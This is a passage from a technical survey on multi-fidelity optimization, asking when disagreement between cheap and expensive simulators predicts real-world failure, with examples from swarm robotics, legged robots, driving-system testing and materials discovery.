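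The training adds a penalty called the *interval score*. For a 95% prediction interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. An interval of width 4 that misses by 0.5 scores 24, while an interval of width 5 that contains the result scores 5. The penalty therefore puts strong pressure on the surrogate to widen intervals that miss and to narrow those that are wider than necessary.

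With this change, all 20 Borehole runs ended very close to the true optimum, at a lower cost than a search using only the expensive source. The method also found the best compound in a search for perovskite crystals with low binding energy, where the older method had settled on a worse one. Both cheap sources in that search overrated the compounds by giving lower energies than the expensive source. The new surrogate still gives each pair of sources a single overall correlation, so its selectivity comes from better uncertainty estimates, not from an explicit map of where each source is reliable. The method also samples cheap sources near their own best scores, where model exploitation is most likely.

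### Robust multi-fidelity search

Another approach is meant to limit the damage when a cheap source turns out to be useless. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, first demonstrate the damage by maximizing a six-dimensional test function with a cheap source at a fifth of the cost of the expensive one. When the cheap source was a biased version of the same function, a multi-fidelity search converged faster than a search using only the expensive source. When it was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity search never caught up with the expensive-only search, even with a large budget.

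Their method, robust MFBO, runs two searches side by side. The conservative search considers only expensive runs. The multi-fidelity search uses a joint surrogate for all the sources and may propose a cheap run. In each round, the method accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if it passes two tests:

- The joint surrogate already predicts the expensive score of the *conservative* search's plan with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
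- The proposed run should provide at least c₂ units of information about the best expensive score, per unit of cost.

If either test fails, the method runs the expensive simulator on the conservative plan and gives the result to both searches. Otherwise, it carries out the multi-fidelity proposal and gives the conservative search the joint surrogate's prediction for the conservative plan, as if the expensive simulator had run there. The first test ensures that this prediction is close to the true value, so the conservative search should follow nearly the same path as a search that never used a cheap source.

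At the end, the method excludes any plan whose predicted expensive score has a standard deviation above c₁. Plan B, with a standard deviation of 3, would be excluded unless c₁ were very large. The method then picks the remaining plan with the highest predicted score and runs the expensive simulator on it to check the prediction.

Mikkola and colleagues prove a "no harm" theorem. With a budget for one extra expensive run, the method's regret exceeds that of the search without cheap sources by at most

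ε × max(T M d^(T+1), 2)

with a probability that depends on a chosen level q. Here T is the number of expensive runs that the original budget allows, d is the number of design variables, and M measures how sensitive each choice of plan is to the earlier data. The tolerance ε and the level q together determine c₁. For ε = 0.1 and q = 0.9, c₁ is about 0.05.

The guarantee is weak because d^(T+1) grows fast. M is at least 1, so with two variables and five runs the permitted extra regret is at least 0.1 × 5 × 2⁶ = 32, although the test functions' scores only range from 0 to 1. The authors acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds. The proof also assumes that the joint surrogate has the correct covariance function. If a misleading low-fidelity source makes the surrogate overconfident, the standard deviation in the first test can be too small, and the test may accept a proposal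 it should reject.

The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. Mikkola and colleagues combined the method with three sampling rules and repeated each test 100 times, with c₁ and c₂ both set to 0.1. When the cheap source was the expensive function times −1, the method found the optimum on a smaller budget than the ordinary multi-fidelity methods, though the difference was small for the knowledge gradient. When they added a large oscillation to the cheap source, the method did about as well as a search without cheap sources. They note that Poloczek and colleagues had used a similar test with an oscillation 200 times smaller than the function's average, so those earlier results tested robustness only mildly.

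Robustness can also reduce the benefit of a good cheap source. One test involved tuning a prediction program that combines 100 decision trees, with a 10-tree version as an excellent cheap source. The robust method was nearly as fast as the ordinary one under one sampling rule, but under another it led for the first half of the budget and then fell behind. But in a test with three cheap sources of varying quality, the ordinary methods spent about 40% of their queries on sources that were irrelevant or not worth their cost, while the robust method largely avoided them. On a second such problem, the robust method clearly improved results with only one of the three sampling rules.

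Even an informative low-fidelity source helps only if its runs use few enough resources. When Kandasamy and colleagues increased the resources for a low-fidelity run to half those for a high-fidelity run, MF-GP-UCB did no better than a search that used only the high-fidelity function. But a search can still waste its budget on a source that uses many resources. In a test by Mikkola and colleagues, one ordinary method used 82% of its budget on an irrelevant source whose runs each took 80% of the resources of a high-fidelity run.

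### Using uncertainty to choose expensive checks

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty helps when the fast model is a neural network and the number of possible designs is enormous. They designed metal patterns that block or pass radio waves between 20 and 30 GHz. Each pattern has 45 free pixels, which allows about 35 trillion designs. They trained and tested the network on 10,000 designs that an electromagnetic solver had analysed over two months.

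They estimated the network's error from physics. Because the electromagnetic field must be continuous across the surface, the reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T satisfy two equations:

1 + Re(R) = Re(T)

Im(R) = Im(T)

The network predicts R and T separately, so its predictions can violate these equations, and the size of the violation serves as the uncertainty estimate. On 1,000 held-out designs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.75 with the network's actual error. Disagreement among ten networks did about as well (0.54 to 0.75) but required training all ten. The held-out designs were random, not chosen by an optimizer.

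The search used *particle swarm optimization* rather than Bayesian optimization. This method moves a population of designs through the space over many rounds. In the standard version, every design also moves towards the best one found so far. The next table shows how many of 100 searches found a design that met the target according to the solver.

| What guided the search | Blocking pattern | Passing pattern |
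|---|---|---|
| Network's score, with a pull towards the best design so far | 10 | 0 |
| Network's score, without that pull | 28 | 99 |
| Disagreement among ten networks | 24 | 99 |
| Violation of the physical equations | 23 | 96 |
| Solver's score for every design | 79 | 100 |

The standard version failed because a design with a falsely good score could attract the whole population. Removing this attraction solved most of the problem for the passing pattern, which was common in the training data, but not for the rarer blocking pattern. Steering towards uncertain designs was no better than following the network's score. In all of these searches except the last, the solver checked the selected designs only after the search finished, so its results could not correct it.

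Xue and colleagues then ran the solver on one design in every round and used the result to guide the next round. The search moved towards designs that had done well in the solver. After two rounds without improvement, it switched to designs with high uncertainty until one did better in the solver. They report that success rose from under 10% to over 50%, with about a tenth of the computation needed to use the solver throughout. The workflow introduced solver feedback and the switching rule together, so the improvement is not due to the uncertainty measure alone. Uncertainty brought no benefit in the searches without feedback, so much of its value probably comes from helping to choose which designs to run through the solver while the search can still use the results.

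## How well disagreement predicts failure in reality

Most of the methods so far use the gap between two simulators to predict scores on the more expensive one. Predicting those scores well doesn't show that the gap also predicts failure in reality.

If a plan scores lower in the expensive simulator than in the cheap one, it should also score lower in reality than in the cheap one, as long as the expensive simulator is reasonably accurate. A more speculative hypothesis is that the plan will also score lower in reality than in the expensive simulator.

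### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a check raises an alarm when the two models' scores for a plan differ by more than 1 point, and a plan counts as a failure if its real score is more than 1 point below its cheap score. The four invented plans then cover all four combinations of alarm or no alarm and failure or no failure.

| | Plan fails in reality | Plan works in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Models disagree** | Caught: B | False alarm: D |
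| **Models agree** | Missed: C | Rightly passed: A |

A one-sided check would also pass D. Any threshold low enough to flag C would also flag A, because C has the smaller gap.

The value of a check depends on how common failures are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans would fail, and the check flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 good plans. Only 31% of the flagged plans (80 of 260) would fail. Of the 740 plans that pass, 20 would fail, or 2.7%. But an optimizer picks the passing plan with the highest score, and the bad plans that the check misses tend to have falsely high scores, as C does. The plan it picks can therefore be far more likely to fail than the average passing plan.

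### 1,021 swarm controllers

The largest test of this kind comes from swarm robotics, in which many simple robots run the same control program. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) covers 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies. The programs were produced by 18 design methods for 45 missions, such as gathering on a black patch of floor or carrying virtual items to a nest. Every program had a score from the simulator used to design it and a score from a swarm of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots. Ligot and Birattari then ran all the programs on a second simulator.

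The second simulator was the same software with different noise settings, so it took no more computation to run. It had three times as much noise in the wheels, and robots failed to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. The noise in the light sensor rose from 0.05 to 0.90, on a scale of 0 to 1. Ligot and Birattari had found these settings by trial and error in an earlier study, while trying to reproduce a robot experiment in which the method that won in simulation lost in reality. The settings were not designed to make the simulator more accurate.

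They measured the error of a prediction as

((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

An error of 1 means the prediction is off by as much as the real score. They also compared 43,520 pairs of programs and checked whether each simulator picked the program that did better on the robots. The *regret* is the real score lost by picking the wrong program, as a share of the better program's score. The last column of the table uses a simulator with randomly chosen noise settings.

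| Measure | Design simulator | Second simulator | Random simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, all programs | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Median error, evolved neural networks | almost 26 | 1.0 | 1.58 |
| Median error, modular programs | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Median error, human designers | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Better program picked | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Average regret | 26% | 22% | 24% |

About half of the programs were neural networks optimized by an evolutionary algorithm. For these, an error of 26 means that the design simulator typically predicted about six times the real score. Modular methods have less freedom because they assemble ready-made behaviours into a small decision program, and the design simulator already predicted their scores fairly accurately. The second simulator removed most of the error for the neural networks and made little difference to the rest. This is good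 evidence that a drop in score between two simulators predicts a drop in reality.

There is also some evidence that such plans lose score again in reality. Even on the second simulator, the median error for the neural networks was about 11 times that for the modular programs, so the family most affected by the change of simulator was also the one the second simulator predicted worst. But this compares whole families, and none of the study's three measures is the correlation between the two losses for individual programs.

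Ligot and Birattari had already used some of the study's missions and design methods to choose the second simulator's settings, so the test was not entirely independent. Most programs also ran only once on the robots, so luck affected many of the real-world scores.

### A good forecast of the drop, a poor ranking

A simulator can predict the size of a drop well and still rank programs badly. Three invented programs show how.

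| Program | Design simulator | Second simulator | Robots | Error, design | Error, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network 1 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Neural network 2 | 28 | 9 | 6 | 13.4 | 0.25 |
| Modular program | 20 | 19 | 15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The second simulator greatly reduces the errors for both neural networks and correctly moves the modular program from last place to first. But it lowers both networks' scores by about the same factor, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

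The real data follow the same pattern. For pairs from different families, the second simulator picked the better program 67% of the time, against 51% for the design simulator. For pairs from the same family, the figures were 46% and 45%, both slightly below chance. The second simulator was useful for detecting a kind of program that exploits the design simulator, but not for choosing between two programs of that kind.

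Programs within a family may have differed little in real performance. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested several neural-network methods on five missions, and the resulting programs are part of the larger dataset. The networks did well in simulation, but on the robots the differences between the methods disappeared, and all of them did at best slightly better than a program that makes robots wander at random. With real scores so close, a single run on the robots could easily put two programs in the wrong order.

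The random program scored about the same in simulation as in reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate for behaviour that nobody had optimized in it. Its errors showed up with the optimized networks. Hasselmann and colleagues suspect friction in particular, because simulated robots slide along walls and past each other, while real ones get stuck. Ligot and Birattari's second simulator changed only the noise, so it would have the same fault, and comparing the two simulators could not reveal it.

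Simulators can rank plans well in other settings. *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers* (2026) tested 25 controllers for an artificial leg on each of three people. Simulated and real scores correlated above 0.96 for every person, even though the researchers had used the simulator to select the controllers. Each person's best controller in reality was among the simulator's top five. The simulator replays some recorded motion instead of predicting it, which probably leaves fewer errors to exploit.

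*H2RBench* (2026) compared four methods of teaching robots to handle objects, using four tasks. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.97 when the training data came only from robots, and 0.89 when the most human demonstrations were added. Both results compare a single simulator with reality, so they do not test whether disagreement between simulators predicts real failure. But they suggest that the poor ranking in the swarm study is partly due to how heavily its design methods exploited the simulator.

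### A different simulator, not necessarily a better one

A plan can fail simply because conditions differ from those in which the optimizer found it, though the usual explanation for a drop in performance is that reality is more complex than the simulator. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (2019), Ligot and Birattari moved control programs from one simulator to another that was no more complex, and performance still dropped. It also dropped when they replaced the hand-picked second simulator with ones sampled at random around the original.

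A plan that relies on precise details of one simulator will probably lose more score than a robust plan under any change to those details, whether or not the change is realistic. This helps to explain how a simulator with an implausibly noisy light sensor could improve predictions.

Random changes to the simulator work nearly as well as carefully chosen ones if there are enough of them. In their 2022 study, Ligot and Birattari ran programs on between 1 and 500 randomly sampled simulators and used the median score as the prediction. With 50 simulators, the median error was 0.295, compared with 0.41 for one random simulator and 0.26 for the hand-picked one. Using more than ten simulators did not significantly reduce the error. Predictions from 30 or 50 simulators identified the better of two programs 53% of the time, and predictions from 500 did so slightly less often.

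A sampled simulator's distance from the design simulator had almost no correlation with its usefulness (between −0.02 and 0.03 on all three measures). However, Ligot and Birattari had tuned the range of noise settings to reproduce earlier robot results, so the samples were not completely arbitrary.

If the second simulator predicts reality better, it might make sense to design programs on it from the start. Ligot and Birattari tried this with one modular method and one neural-network method. They produced 80 programs for two missions and ran each on 20 robots. The next table shows how far the real score fell below the score in the simulator used for design.

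| Design method | Designed on the first simulator | Designed on the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 29% | 25% |
| Neural network | 81% | 86% |

The differences between the two columns are well within the margin of error. Each optimizer exploited the simulator it was given, so the second simulator's advantage was that no optimizer had searched it.

This is a problem for penalties on the gap, because each round of search makes the second simulator less independent as a check. Where practical, an engineer might therefore keep one simulator out of the search and use it only at the end. Ligot and Birattari suggest a more limited use during the search, stopping optimization once the score on another simulator no longer improves. This still uses the second simulator to select a plan, but with much less selection pressure than optimizing the plan for that simulator.

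### Sim-to-sim checks on walking robots

Researchers who train walking robots in simulation often run the finished policy in a second simulator before risking it on hardware. This is called a *sim-to-sim* check. Humanoid-Gym, a 2024 software package for training humanoid robots, includes such a check.

The results depend heavily on which simulators researchers compare. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained policies that make a simulated humanoid imitate 14 human motions. A run counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table shows success rates for policies trained in a single simulator.

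| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

The policies trained in IsaacSim would look moderately robust when checked in Genesis and almost useless when checked in MuJoCo. Only real trials could show which check is closer to the truth. Training in the first three simulators at once raised the success rate in MuJoCo to 56%. Lei and colleagues also trained policies in several simulators and ran them on a real humanoid. They describe every deployment as successful but give no scores. Unlike the policies tested in MuJoCo, these were also trained with randomized physical settings, so the results don't show whether failure in MuJoCo predicts failure on the robot.

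Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured both drops for the same policy. They chose a four-legged robot's policy that had done well in training but badly in reality, and scored it in the training simulator (IsaacGym), in a second simulator (MuJoCo) and on the robot. The scores run from 0 to 1 and cover six aspects of performance, two of which are how accurately the robot followed commands for speed and for turning rate.

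| Movement and measure | IsaacGym | MuJoCo | Robot | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking forward, turning rate | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.58 | Caught |
| Walking forward, speed | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | False alarm |
| Climbing stairs, turning rate | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Caught |
| Climbing stairs, speed | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | False alarm |

MuJoCo predicted the loss of control over turning almost exactly, but it also predicted a loss of control over speed that did not occur. Its average error was smaller than IsaacGym's overall (0.056 against 0.088 for following commands), but its error for speed alone was about four times IsaacGym's.

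Across 24 scores from Wu and colleagues (four movements on six measures), the drop from IsaacGym to MuJoCo has a correlation of 0.89 with the drop from IsaacGym to the robot. Wu and colleagues do not report this correlation, but it can be calculated from their scores. Some of the correlation is automatic, because both drops are calculated from the same IsaacGym score.

The scores show no sign that performance falls again between MuJoCo and the robot. The correlation between the drop from IsaacGym to MuJoCo and the further drop from MuJoCo to the robot is −0.36. This figure is biased downward, because a MuJoCo score that is too low by chance makes the first drop larger and the second smaller. All 24 cases come from one policy, chosen because it transferred badly, so they are useful as an example but can't show how often a sim-to-sim check would reject a policy that works.

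The second simulator also ranked different training methods fairly well. Wu and colleagues gave four methods an overall score in MuJoCo, then tested a policy from each on the robot.

| Method | MuJoCo score | Survived a sideways pull | Stairs climbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 85 of 85 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 18 of 85 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 85 |
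| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 12 of 85 |

The order for the sideways pull matches the MuJoCo scores exactly, and the order for the stairs differs only in the two middle places. Four methods are a small sample, and the best one was far ahead of the others in reality, which makes the ranking easier to predict. Similarly, the second simulator in the swarm study was better at comparing different kinds of programs than similar programs.

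Some causes of failure are specific to the robot. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) ran one controller on seven types of humanoid robot. The controller completed its tasks on all seven, but it followed speed commands less accurately in reality than in simulation, and the size of this gap varied widely between robots. The paper attributes the large gaps on two full-size robots to their gears and looseness in their joints. Disagreement between two simulators would predict these differences only if the second simulator modelled such details and the first did not.

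### Finding failures cheaply and confirming them

Engineers also search simulators for conditions in which a system breaks a safety requirement, a process called *falsification*. Here the optimizer looks for the worst result instead of the best, so it exploits errors that make the system look less safe than it is. A failure that appears only because the simulator is wrong is called *spurious*.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which automated steering systems leave their lane. They took failures found in one of three driving simulators and repeated them five times in each of the other two. Only 47% of the failures occurred every time, and the rest were specific to one simulator or at least unreliable. The three simulators are not ranked by accuracy, and the study included no real-world trials,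 so some failures that did not recur in the other simulators might still happen on a real road.

Searching two simulators at once for roads on which both show a failure raised the confirmed share to 70%. This comparison favours the joint search, since its failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed confirmation only in the third. The 70% is also an average, and the reliability of agreement between two simulators varied with the steering system being tested. When the simulators BeamNG and Donkey agreed on a failure, the third simulator confirmed it 99% of the time for one steering system but only 25% of the time for another.

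An earlier study, *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023), multiplied the failure probabilities from two general-purpose driving simulators. If a car fails on 80% of similar roads in one simulator and 10% in the other, the combined estimate is 8%. The study compared these estimates with results from a *digital twin*, a detailed simulator of a particular small electric car, which stood in for reality. For one steering system, the correlation with the twin's failure probabilities was 0.65 for one simulator, 0.58 for the other, and 0.71 for the combined estimate. The combined estimate had the highest correlation in four of six such comparisons.

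Multiplying the two simulators' estimates removes false alarms that come from only one of them. On a group of roads with three bends, the steering system failed in one simulator but not in the other or in the twin, and the combined estimate was correctly zero. But multiplication would also give zero for a real failure that only one simulator reproduces. For safety testing, this may be the more serious mistake, because nobody will investigate a failure with an estimated probability of zero.

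If one simulator is more accurate, it can check the failures that the cheaper one finds. Repeating a failure exactly may not work, because a small difference in timing can be enough to turn a collision into a near miss. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead use the cheap failure as a starting point for a new search. In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. Once the cheap simulator has produced a collision, the method proceeds as follows:

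1. Start the expensive simulator ten time steps before the end of the failing run.
2. Search for disturbances from there that cause a collision.
3. If the search finds one, start again four steps earlier, and continue back to the beginning.
4. If five starting points in a row produce no collision, reject the failure as spurious.

Starting near the end keeps the runs short, so the method can reject many spurious failures with little computation. In three tests with different kinds of error in the cheap simulator, the method found a collision using 28% to 44% as many steps in the expensive simulator as a direct search needed. Reusing the policy learned in the cheap simulator reduced this to between 6% and 34%. The search in the cheap simulator also took 25,600 to 112,000 steps, so the overall saving depends on how much less computation each of those steps takes than a step in the expensive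 simulator.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, let the optimizer choose between the two simulators throughout the search. They linked the simulators with Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula and tested the method on three simple control problems, where the expensive simulator was five times as expensive to run as the cheap one. The method found about as many failures as a search using only the expensive simulator, with 10% to 24% fewer expensive runs on average. But on a simulated moon landing, its worst failure was less severe than the worst found with the expensive simulator alone. They do not report how many of the cheap simulator's failures were spurious.

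Rerunning the cheap simulator's failures on the expensive one removes only false alarms. If the cheap simulator shows a safe result where the expensive one would show a collision, that case is not sent for confirmation. Some expensive runs therefore need to test cases that look safe on the cheap simulator, especially where the two simulators have rarely been compared.

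## What agreement cannot show: errors both models share

Comparing two simulators exposes an error only if the error differs between them. Plan C, the worst of the four invented plans, has therefore passed every check based on the gap between their results.

### Splitting each model's error

We can write each model's score as the real score plus two errors:

f_L(x) = f(x) + c(x) + u_L(x)

f_H(x) = f(x) + c(x) + u_H(x)

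The *shared error* c(x) is the same in both models, while the *separate errors* u_L(x) and u_H(x) each belong to one model. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the inter-fidelity gap:

f_L(x) − f_H(x) = u_L(x) − u_H(x)

Subtracting one model's score from the other cancels both the real score and any error the models share. For plan B, the cheap model's error is 8.5 and the expensive model's is 0.5, so the gap of 8 includes nearly all of the cheap model's error. For plan C, the errors are 9.5 and 9.2, so the gap is only 0.3 and leaves out the 9.2 they share.

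The numbers for one plan do not determine exactly how much of the error is shared. At plan C, the shared error could be 9.2, with separate errors of 0.3 and 0, or 9, with separate errors of 0.5 and 0.2. Over many plans, we can determine the split if we assume that the shared error and the two separate errors vary independently, because the shared error then accounts for all of the correlation between the two models' errors.

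### Two worlds with the same scores

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study shared errors among language models that grade other models' answers. The grading models correspond to the simulators, and the answers correspond to the plans. They prove that an error the graders share cannot be distinguished from real quality using the scores alone.

The proof replaces the real score f(x) with f(x) + h(x) and the shared error c(x) with c(x) − h(x), where h(x) is any function that averages zero over the plans. Both models' scores stay the same because h(x) cancels. Plan C could have a real score of 4 and a shared error of 9.2, or a real score of 13.2 and no shared error. Any calculation that uses only the two models' scores gives the same result in both cases. Simulating more plans cannot distinguish the two cases, because the substitution leaves the scores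 unchanged at every plan. Adding a third model with the same shared error cannot distinguish them either.

Telling a shared error from a correct prediction requires information beyond the two models' scores, such as a real measurement or an assumption about the errors. For example, Poloczek and colleagues' optimizer can estimate an error that several cheap models share, but only because it treats the expensive model as correct.

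Afrin and Shihab also give formulas for J models whose separate errors all have the same variance. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which for two models is a quarter of the squared gap. On average over the plans,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

Averaging over more models reduces their separate errors but not the error they share. Disagreement depends only on the separate errors. Two hypothetical pairs of models show how misleading disagreement can be.

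| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the mean score's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that mostly agrees | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Pair that often disagrees | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 |

The second pair disagrees 20 times as much, yet its mean score is more accurate.

If ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors, J models reduce the variance by as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would. With ρ = 0.5, two models are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

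### Choosing the best of 1,000 plans

A search makes shared errors worse, because it picks the plan with the highest score. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect for a search that scores K candidates and keeps the best. If extreme errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance v, the winner overstates its real quality by at most

√(2v ln K)

on average, plus any constant error that applies to every candidate. The winner's real score falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice √(2v ln K) on average. The bound grows slowly with K, so going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it by only 41%. But v includes the variance of the shared error, so adding models cannot bring the bound close to zero.

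Suppose 1,000 plans all have the same real score, so every difference between their simulated scores is error. Each model's error is the sum of a shared error and a separate error of its own, all independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The cheap model's error then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Because of the optimizer's curse, the best of 1,000 such scores is on average 3.24 standard deviations too high, so the best cheap score overstates its plan's real score by 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6, which is below the bound of 5.3. The shared error and the cheap model's separate error have equal variance, so each contributes half of this on average, about 2.3.

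Suppose the engineer chooses the plan with the best cheap score from 1,000 plans on which the two models agree exactly. On these plans u_L equals u_H, and their common value has a variance of only ½. The total variance is 1.5, so the chosen plan's cheap score overstates its real score by 3.24 × √1.5, or about 4.0. The shared error now makes up two thirds of that overstatement, about 2.6.

| How the engineer picks the winner | Overstatement | Shared part | Separate part |
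|---|---|---|---|
| Best cheap score of 1,000 plans | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Best cheap score of 1,000 plans with zero gap | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Best average of two models, 1,000 plans | 4.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Best average of ten models, 1,000 plans | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

Screening out plans on which the simulators disagree lowers the selected plan's total error but raises the part that both simulators share. The simulators' separate errors vary less among the remaining plans, so a plan needs more shared error to get the highest score. Averaging the two simulators' scores has exactly the same effect as keeping only the plans they score equally, without discarding any plans.

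In practice, screening also shrinks the pool. If the engineer starts with 1,000 plans and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps, the winner's cheap score is 3.1 too high, and 2.0 of that is error both simulators share. Much of that improvement comes from searching fewer plans. The best cheap score among 100 random plans would be 3.5 too high, with 1.8 of that shared.

Afrin and Shihab checked their bounds in 120 simulated settings with Gaussian errors and up to 32 candidates. The winner's average overstatement was at most 56% of the bound in every setting, partly because the candidates differed in real quality and a good one could win without a large error in its favor. The bounds also hold for an optimizer that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the next candidate's error averages zero and has the same limited spread, whatever the optimizer has seen so far. An optimizer breaks this condition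 if it finds a region where the shared error is high and keeps sampling there.

### When a gap is informative about the remaining error

Once both models have scored a plan, the natural estimate of its real score is the average of the two. Its error is c + (u_L + u_H)/2, and its covariance with the gap is

[Var(u_L) − Var(u_H)] / 2

If the two separate errors have the same variance, the covariance between the gap and the error of the average is zero. If the errors are also Gaussian, the gap is independent of the error of the average and so carries no information about it. In the example with variances of 1, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1.22 whether the models agree exactly or differ by 5 points.

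If the expensive model has smaller separate errors, the best estimate gives its score more weight. For example, if the separate errors have variance 4 in the cheap model and 1 in the expensive one, the cheap model's score gets a weight of 0.2 and the expensive model's gets 0.8. The gap between the two scores is again independent of the error that remains in the estimate.

A larger gap between the two simulators' scores can even predict a smaller further drop in reality. When all three variances are 1, the correlation between the gap, f_L − f_H, and the further drop, f_H − f, is −0.5. An expensive simulator's score that is too low increases the gap and reduces the further drop, as with Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot.

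The gap becomes a useful warning if some plans are harder than others for both simulators to model. Suppose all three parts of the error have a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of plans and 3 on the other 10%, perhaps gaits with slipping feet. A gap of 6 then raises the probability that a plan is hard to model from 10% to 99%, and a gap of zero lowers it to 3.6%. The neural networks in the swarm study, which both simulators predicted badly, fit this pattern.

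Among 1,000 plans with zero gap between the simulators, about 36 are hard to model, and the plan with the best score is almost certain to be one of them. Its simulated score exceeds its real score by about 7.8 on average, compared with 10.6 for the plan with the best cheap score among 1,000 unscreened plans. The shared part of the error hardly changes, at 5.2 instead of 5.3.

Also, disagreement is a warning sign only if whatever makes a plan hard to model causes the two simulators' predictions to differ. If both simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions for plans that depend on it can share a large error without an unusual gap between them.

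### Where shared errors come from

Two models of the same system can share errors for several reasons:

- Both may omit the same physics, as the two swarm simulators probably did with friction.
- Both may take the same measurements as inputs. If a data sheet overstates the grip of the floor, every simulator that uses it will overrate gaits that need grip.
- Both may compute the same objective. If the score counts only distance covered, a gait that ruins the motors can win in every simulator. Even a real trial would miss this problem if the engineer scored it by distance alone.
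- The cheap model may have learned from the expensive one. A surrogate fitted to a solver's output inherits the solver's errors, so the gap measures only how well the surrogate imitates the solver.

The gap between results on a coarse and a fine grid has a similarly narrow meaning. A flow simulator divides space into cells and solves its equations approximately. Smaller cells bring the result closer to the exact solution of those equations, whether or not the equations describe the real flow. Suppose a design's real score is 7, but the exact solution gives it 10 because the equations ignore the air's viscosity. If the numerical error falls to a quarter each time the cell width halves, finer grids bring the score closer to 10.

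| Cell width | Score | Gap to the next finer grid | Score minus real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 12 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1 mm | 10.5 | 0.38 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 mm | 10.13 | 0.09 | 3.13 |
| 0.25 mm | 10.03 | | 3.03 |

The gap between neighbouring grids shrinks towards zero, and the overstatement settles at 3. When refining the grid no longer changes the results, the engineer has shown that the program solves its equations accurately. To detect the missing viscosity, the engineer needs a model with different equations, like the expensive one in the wing-section test by Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues.

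### Materials discovery

Researchers who look for new crystals rely on two closely related kinds of model. *Density functional theory* (DFT) approximates the energy of a material from the behaviour of its electrons. A *learned potential* is a neural network that imitates DFT with a small fraction of the computation. Here the learned potential is the cheap model, DFT is the expensive one, and making the material is the real trial.

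Several learned potentials shared a well-known error that DFT did not have. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three widely used potentials on atoms that heat had pushed away from their resting positions. All three tended to predict forces that were too weak. For each of 1,000 compounds, they fitted a line to the predicted forces against the DFT forces, and for more than 90% of the compounds the slope was below 1 in every potential. Predicted vibration frequencies were also too low for most of the 229 materials in another test.

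The researchers attribute this "softening" to training data that consist mostly of atoms near their resting positions. An ensemble of the three potentials would have shared the bias, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring. Comparing them with DFT, which did not have this error, could reveal it, and a correction based on a single DFT calculation removed much of it.

Developers have since reduced the problem. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that on highly distorted structures, its largest potentials predict forces that are 98% of the DFT values, but a small version predicts only 86%. Developers still train many potentials on the same few DFT datasets, and *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) names three popular ones.

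A learned potential that agrees almost perfectly with DFT still has DFT's errors. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, point out that the usual uncertainty estimates for learned potentials ignore these errors, which are often the main source of disagreement with experiments. To account for them, they combine potentials trained on five versions of DFT and use experimental data to set how much uncertainty the spread in the potentials' predictions should represent.

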